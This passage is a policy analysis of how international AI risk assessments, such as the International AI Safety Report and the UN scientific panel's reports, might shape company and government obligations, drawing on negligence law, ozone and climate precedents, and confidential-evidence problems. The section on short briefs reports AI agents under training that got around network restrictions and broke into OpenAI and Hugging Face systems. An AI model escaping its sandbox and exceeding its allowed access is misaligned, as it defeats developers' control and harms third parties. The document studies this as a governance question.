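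The evidence would be stronger if a company had written a specific finding into its framework soon after publication, cited the report as its reason, and given something up to do so. No clear example is known. The frameworks therefore show that firms accepted voluntary obligations, but not that they based those obligations on the Safety Report's findings.

### Firms hold the evidence

An ozone panel could tell a chemical company something new about the stratosphere, but the Safety Report can seldom tell a leading AI developer anything new, because much of its evidence comes from the developers. For instance, the report records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies had added these safeguards before the report described the tests.

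A report may be most useful to a developer as a source of information about its competitors. A company that learns its rivals found the same danger has less reason to fear losing customers if it adds a safeguard. The report could also help smaller developers, which cannot afford to test for such dangers themselves.

Dependence on companies also limits what a report can find. Participants in the July meeting complained that outsiders see little of how leading laboratories manage risk beyond what the laboratories choose to publish. A company that dislikes the likely findings can publish less, whereas no government could stop other countries from measuring the ozone over its territory. SB 53's incident reports and the AI Office's information requests give outsiders facts that companies would otherwise keep private, so these requirements may influence future assessments more than past assessments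 influenced them.

Some firms also employ people who contribute to the reports or review them. The main examples are the four company employees on the UN panel and the eighteen companies that reviewed the Safety Report. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, also informally reviewed the 2026 edition. A government's nominee may also report back what the other reviewers thought, but a company's employee often works near the people who decide whether to release a model and can tell them.

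That employee also has a personal interest in the company's profits. She might ask for softer wording on a danger her employer's products create, and she might sincerely believe it is more accurate. The Safety Report's writers can reject such comments. Nobody has shown that they gave way to any, or that a reviewer changed a company's position.

### When a report becomes notice

A published finding can also affect a firm that rejects it, because a prominent report makes it harder for the firm to claim that it didn't know about a danger. In negligence law, a firm can be liable if it fails to take reasonable care against a danger it knew or should have known about.

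American courts have long expected manufacturers to keep up with science. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about a worker who had handled asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. The court required them to follow scientific discoveries about their products and presumed that they knew the findings. Whether AI software counts as a product for this purpose is still disputed, but ordinary negligence also depends on what a defendant could foresee.

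The judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that a safeguard would cost a developer $2 million and would prevent an accident that would cost other people $500 million. If a reasonable developer would put the chance of the accident at 0.1%, the expected loss is $0.5 million, and leaving out the safeguard is not negligent. If a public report would lead a reasonable developer to put the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $5 million, and leaving it out is negligent. The danger itself has not changed between the two cases. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the reasoning is the same when they don't.

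A plaintiff can use a report to show that a defendant had been warned, without proving that everything in the report is true. American courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but this rule does not cover statements offered only to show that the defendant received a warning. The eighteen companies that reviewed the Safety Report would find it especially hard to deny that they had been warned.

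The UN panel's report might be the more useful of the two in lawsuits about chatbots. Tanner and colleagues note that it documents links between sycophancy and severe harm to mental health. A company that did nothing about sycophancy after July 2026 would have trouble arguing that such harm was unforeseeable. The report is less useful for older cases, because companies could not have had notice from it before it was published.

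Courts treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, so the Safety Report's description of what twelve developers promise could also help a plaintiff show what another developer could have been expected to do. Following common practice is not a complete defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners did not supply radios.

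In 2021 a Dutch court relied partly on IPCC reports when it ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030. In 2024 an appeals court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but cancelled the order, because the science did not establish a particular percentage for a single company. Courts would find it even harder to derive a specific duty for one firm from the AI reports, which describe risks from a whole class of systems and contain nothing as definite as an emissions figure.

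A developer would have other defences. A general warning that AI can help attackers is weak evidence of a defect in one model. The plaintiff must also show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, which is hard if a criminal could have used a competitor's model instead. Both reports also stress that much of the evidence is uncertain, and a defendant can quote those passages. No court appears to have used either report as notice in a published judgment so far.

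If courts begin to use the reports, a firm will have a reason to act on a finding whether or not it thinks the experts treated it fairly. The judge or jury will have to find the report credible, and the firm's opinion will matter much less. This fits the view that firms comply because of interest and enforcement better than the view that they comply because they were treated fairly. Companies that review drafts will also have a new reason to press for vague wording, because a specific warning is more dangerous to them in court.

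### Why there is so little compliance to observe

Testing whether a legitimate report makes states and firms keep a rule requires a rule based on that report and enough time to see whether they follow it. Very few existing obligations come close to meeting both conditions.

| Obligation | Legal or voluntary | Connection to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises at Seoul, May 2024 | Voluntary | Made days after the interim Safety Report |
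| EU rules for general-purpose AI, enforceable since August 2026 | Legal | Shared experts and subjects |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Legal | Mostly through the state's own report |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Legal | At most indirect, through California |
| US order on access to new models, June 2026 | Voluntary | None known |

Part of the explanation is that the reports are recent. The first full Safety Report is less than two years old, and the UN panel has published only a preliminary report. But the Montreal Protocol's parties agreed to phase out CFCs within about two years of the Ozone Trends Panel's findings, which they could do because they already had a treaty with a procedure for tightening limits. The AI panels report to meetings that have no power to tighten limits, and the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more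 session of the Global Dialogue.

The United States has also chosen voluntary arrangements. Under its June 2026 order, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Few governments want to bind their own companies if the country with most of the leading developers will not. China is promoting its own organisation for cooperation on AI, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe saw no clear commitments in that organisation, and they doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem.

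Another obstacle is that there is no agreed quantity to limit. Negotiators could set treaty limits in tonnes of CFCs or sulphur because scientists could link those tonnes to damage. Training computation is easy to count, and the EU uses it to decide which models need more scrutiny, but it is a crude guide to danger. Both AI reports identify gaps in how developers measure risk before they release a system. Lawmakers have therefore mostly required companies to publish plans and report incidents.

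Compliance with rules like these will be hard to interpret. A large developer can comply with much of SB 53 by publishing a framework it would have written anyway and keeping promises it chose itself. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow obligation. Incident reports are a better test because a company has something to lose by sending one, but outsiders will not know how many incidents it left out. There is no example yet, for either AI report, of the fourth link, the acceptance of tighter rules after new findings.

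Governments do have one deadline, a UN review in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The UN panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. If governments included a finding from that report in the common understandings, they would be accepting the finding without taking on any obligation.

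## Should governments approve the text of AI assessments?

Governments should probably not approve the main AI assessments line by line. Approval would delay the findings in a field that changes within months, and it would achieve little while the United States stays out. But governments can easily ignore a report they only receive, so they should be asked to respond formally to its findings. Line-by-line approval makes more sense for definitions and methods of measurement, which change more slowly.

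### One report or two?

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that no single report can meet every need. Governments are more likely to accept a report if many of them take part, but wide participation slows the work. A report that covers every country's concerns may lose focus. One that relies strictly on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest data, much of which companies keep to themselves.

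Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would write a broad one with governments over several years, much as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. They considered three hosts for the annual report and found problems with each. The national AI safety institutes belonged to a small group of friendly and mostly rich countries. The OECD could not easily include China as an equal, and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, had less secure funding.

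Only the annual report exists in roughly this form, and governments have no slower report that they helped to write. The International AI Safety Report is independent and narrow, although it still depends on a British government institute instead of a permanent international host. The UN panel's report is also annual and independent, and the resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), contains no step for governments to approve the text.

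Pouget and colleagues had warned against a scientist-led UN process because it might dilute the discussion of advanced AI's risks and lose the political benefit of involving governments. The dilution has not happened. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and says much less about harms from existing systems. The warning about losing the political benefit may have been right, since 117 governments voted for the panel's members but none has had to agree to a finding.

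The threshold claim also raises a problem for the two-report plan. Suppose a government gives the fast report 8 for salience, 8 for credibility and 3 for legitimacy. It gives the slow report 3 for salience, because the findings are out of date, 7 for credibility and 8 for legitimacy. If a report needs at least 5 on every attribute to have influence, neither report influences this government, even though each attribute scores high in at least one of them.

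Two reports would still help if some governments relied on one and some on the other, or if the UN process added to the legitimacy of the faster report. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the UN could sign an agreement with the host of the annual report and formally request each edition as a source for its own work. They advise against delaying either report to wait for the other.

### Approval by consensus or by vote

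Supporters of IPCC-style approval assume that governments will not reopen a text they have negotiated. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites research that found approved IPCC summaries had a "perceived binding force" in climate talks. IPCC approval worked best for physical science, while passages about responsibility and money became vaguer. Delegates approving an AI report might well remove a statement about which countries' companies develop nearly all the leading models, like the one in the UN panel's preliminary report.

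Consensus would also give every government a veto. The United States, which has the most leading developers, could block findings it disliked if it took part. If it stayed away, other governments' approval would not make it more awkward for the United States to deny the findings later. Approval could still commit China, India and the European Union to the findings, which has some value, but it would delay the assessment and weaken its wording.

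Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to avoid the veto by proposing that a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, approve an annual report written by independent experts. The council would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds vote. Any member could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take 27 votes. Any 14 governments could therefore protect a sentence from amendment, but they could also block approval of the whole report.

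Morse and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 states approves updates to safety standards. Their procedure would probably be quicker than the IPCC's, but it would do less to secure acceptance, because a government that lost a vote could quote the footnote recording its objection whenever someone cited the finding. The ozone treaty binds governments that lose a vote on tighter limits, but those governments agreed to this when they ratified it. The General Assembly did not create such a council when it set up the AI panel four months after the proposal.

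### Leaving the text to scientists

The case for full independence is that readers will doubt a finding if governments could have changed it. The ozone assessments support this view fairly well. Scientists wrote the executive summary of the 1994 assessment themselves, and governments tightened limits several times after reports that none of them had approved line by line. The ozone case shows that governments can act on a text they haven't approved, but it doesn't show that independence caused the tighter limits, because cheap substitutes also helped a great deal.

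The panel also has to show outsiders that it is independent. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not publish its members' individual interests. They want it to explain how it reaches conclusions when members disagree, and to keep public records of its deliberations. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear separation from the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy aims.

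Most of these changes have few drawbacks and could reassure governments on both sides of the argument about independence. Publishing the deliberations is riskier, because a member from a country that punishes dissent may speak less freely if her government can read the minutes. The panel could instead publish reviewers' comments and its replies, as the IPCC does, without naming the members who argued each side.

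Bommasani proposes giving scientists an even larger leading role. He argues that the Safety Report gathers evidence but that no established process helps AI researchers form a consensus. He suggests that NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, could try to fill this gap with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates, with researchers surveyed before and after each one. NeurIPS is the best-known meeting in AI research and drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed.

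Some researchers object that policy is not the conference's business. He replies that the conference has always widened its scope and that his questions, such as which tests of a model are trustworthy, are technical. Others object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too, and that people who disagree about the biggest risks can still agree on how to measure them.

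The proposal would be credible to researchers, but its legitimacy is more doubtful. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if it is expert and open to scientists, whereas governments also ask whether anyone considered their concerns. Countries with few AI researchers would have little say, and some of their scientists have trouble getting visas. The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but a government that already distrusts those companies may disagree.

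Singapore's government has tried something similar, hosting a second meeting of AI scientists in May 2026 that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Scientists can agree more easily on what to study than on how dangerous a system is, and agreeing on research priorities obliges nobody to act. NeurIPS would probably also have the most success with narrow technical questions.

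### How quickly a report goes out of date

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6)

| Time since the evidence | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
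| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year, the gap between annual reports | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 3 years, a typical cycle for the UN-backed biodiversity panel | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 6 years, a typical IPCC cycle | 20 | about 1 million times |

If the best systems could complete one-hour tasks when the authors stopped collecting evidence, they could complete ten-hour tasks a year later. The same growth rate gives a million hours after six years, about 500 years of full-time work. The trend may not last, and "task length" would lose its meaning long before then, so this is not a sensible forecast. But a six-year cycle is clearly useless for telling governments what current systems can do.

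The growth rate is better established than the task lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, so annual growth would still be between about 8 and 13 times. The task lengths rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

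The evidence in annual reports also gets older than the table suggests. If the authors stop collecting evidence two months before publication, governments will be relying on fourteen-month-old evidence by the time the next edition appears, and task length will have grown about fifteenfold. Review adds to the delay, as the IPCC's two main rounds take at least fourteen weeks, in which task length would nearly double.

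Other findings may hold for years, such as an explanation of how training can give a system goals its developers did not intend, or a definition of loss of control. Governments could negotiate these slowly. They could also agree in advance on conditional statements, such as "if a system can complete a certain kind of cyberattack unaided, the usual safeguards are inadequate." Independent scientists could then report within weeks whether a system had met the condition.

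### Do short briefs solve the problem?

The UN panel produced its first thematic brief quickly. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published two technical reports on the attack in late August (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). The panel published its brief about four weeks later, on 21 September.

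The Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel was open about this and released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* as an "advance unedited version". The brief's page promises updates and a list of earlier versions. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it lists safety practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any.

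The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is bolder in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That may be true, but it is a very broad conclusion for a release about one incident, and a government that wants to call the panel alarmist can now quote it.

Many quick briefs also give the panel many chances to make a mistake. If each had a 5% chance of a serious error, ten briefs would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. Errors can get through full review too, as the IPCC's false claim about Himalayan glaciers did. But critics would more readily excuse a mistake in a heavily reviewed report than one in a text the panel released unedited.

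The panel could limit the damage by keeping briefs to narrow factual questions and using each annual report to confirm, correct or withdraw the year's briefs. It already plans to update its preliminary report through the year. Briefs that follow these rules could keep the panel's work salient without much loss of credibility. They would do less for legitimacy, because the panel would have almost no time in four weeks to consult countries with few experts. Those countries may also have preferred a first brief on access to AI.

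### Evidence that companies hold

A fast report can still miss the most important evidence. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* lets the Safety Report's writers use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, but Pouget and colleagues point out that the writers had no way to use confidential data. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel because it warned about companies that assess their own systems but then relied on those companies' test results.

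Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates what outsiders miss. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. In a private version, it called it plausible that the speed had more than doubled. METR read the private version and a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. An assessment based only on public documents would probably have been more confident that research had not yet doubled in speed.

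But few people can check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December to supply the missing material. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off".

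Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Secrecy would also weaken the main advantage of joint authorship for an international panel. Anthropic is unlikely to show a panel with Chinese members what it will not show the British Parliament. Some members would then have to sign findings they could not check, and other governments would learn very little from their signatures.

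Terms of access that let a company veto or redact a review matter even when the company does neither. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and that it redacted nothing. But if companies can veto reviews, readers cannot know how many unfavorable ones went unpublished. Announcing each review before it starts would largely solve this.

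Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, such as the national AI safety institutes, combine and anonymise company data. Anonymising the data is difficult when so few companies lead the field. If an intermediary published the average of two companies' figures, each company could work out the other's exactly. A simpler statement, such as whether any company's model has passed a certain test, would reveal less.

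*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more detail than others. An international panel could adopt this and also publish two estimates, one based only on public evidence and the other on everything its intermediary had seen. Governments that distrusted the intermediary could use the first estimate, and everyone could see how much the secret evidence changed the result.

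### What could connect a finding to an obligation?

Neither the UN consultations planned for 2027 nor the review that follows requires governments to respond to findings. The General Assembly may decide at the review whether the panel and the Global Dialogue should continue, so the panel has a reason not to annoy governments just beforehand.

Setting a deadline for governments to reply in writing would be an easy improvement. Each willing government would say, perhaps within six months, which findings it accepts and what it plans to do about them. Governments would not have to agree on wording, and one that refused to reply could not delay the others. The replies would also provide some of the missing evidence about which governments accept which findings. The General Assembly could add a resolution acknowledging each report, as it does for the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation,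 whose reports governments review but do not approve.

Thresholds tie assessments more closely to action. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes a UN method for monitoring hunger, in which aid can begin once a country passes the second of five levels of food insecurity. An AI threshold might trigger extra testing or a pause before release. Researchers would first have to agree on what to measure, and Bommasani finds that they disagree even about the amount of computation used in training, the measure lawmakers have used most.

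European law may offer the best opportunity. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", and its Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art models of risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on what it means. If a respected scientific body published a list of adequate methods each year, regulators could use it to interpret the duty. The duty would become stricter as the science improved, without a new law, much as adjustments to the ozone treaty need no new ratification. American developers that sell in Europe would have to comply regardless of their own government's view of the scientists.

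A technical panel could also judge which safeguards are feasible and what they cost. Morse and colleagues suggest an advisory council that includes companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The example of the ozone technology panel suggests going further and recruiting mostly from users at first. Banks, hospitals and security companies lose money when an AI agent misbehaves, and their engineers know which safeguards work in practice. Developers could give evidence without voting. But chemical users sent good people to the ozone panel because they expected stricter rules that they could not stop. EU law creates some of that pressure for AI, but current American policy creates very little.

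| Device | Needs a treaty? | Needs the US government? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written replies to findings | No | No | Governments can reply vaguely |
| Threshold that triggers testing | No, if national laws adopt it | Not formally, but its help with access would matter | No agreed measure |
| Scientists' list of state-of-the-art methods | No | No | Regulators and courts need not follow it |
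| Technical panel with industry members | No | No, but it needs some American firms | Firms may not take part seriously |
| Shared limits that governments tighten by vote | Yes | Probably | No agreed quantity to limit |

### Would a closer link politicise the science?

The main objection to all these devices is that governments leave scientists alone only while nothing depends on what they write. At the IPCC, governments fought hardest over the passages closest to an obligation. A simple calculation shows why. A government gains from contesting a finding when

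*q* × *p* × *C* > *F*

where *C* is the cost of the obligation, *p* the chance that the finding leads to it, *q* the chance that contesting the finding removes it, and *F* the cost of the fight in effort and goodwill.

Suppose that an obligation would cost a country $10 billion and that contesting the finding behind it would cost $20 million. If governments approve the text, contesting the finding might work half the time. If the finding has only a 0.1% chance of leading to the obligation, the expected gain from contesting it is $5 million, so the government lets it pass. If a new law raises that chance to 10%, the expected gain is $500 million, and the government will contest the finding.

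Now suppose independent scientists control the text, so contesting it works only 1% of the time. Even with the new law, the expected gain is $10 million, which is less than contesting the text would cost. So the objection is strong when governments approve the text, but much weaker when they cannot change it. This fits the ozone case, where the treaty tied assessments closely to decisions but governments seldom disputed the technology panel's judgements.

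Governments could still fight over the panel's members, its budget or its survival. The United States opposed the AI panel's membership when the panel had no findings and no power over anyone, so separating a panel from obligations does not guarantee that governments will leave it alone. Fixed terms and pooled funding would make such attacks harder. Governments would also have less reason to fight if a finding led first to an undemanding step, such as more testing.

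Protecting the authors helps much less when governments disagree about values. The whaling commission's members could accept their scientists' formula and still refuse to allow a catch, because many of them thought whaling was wrong. Similarly, two governments might accept the same estimate of the danger from an AI system but disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk.
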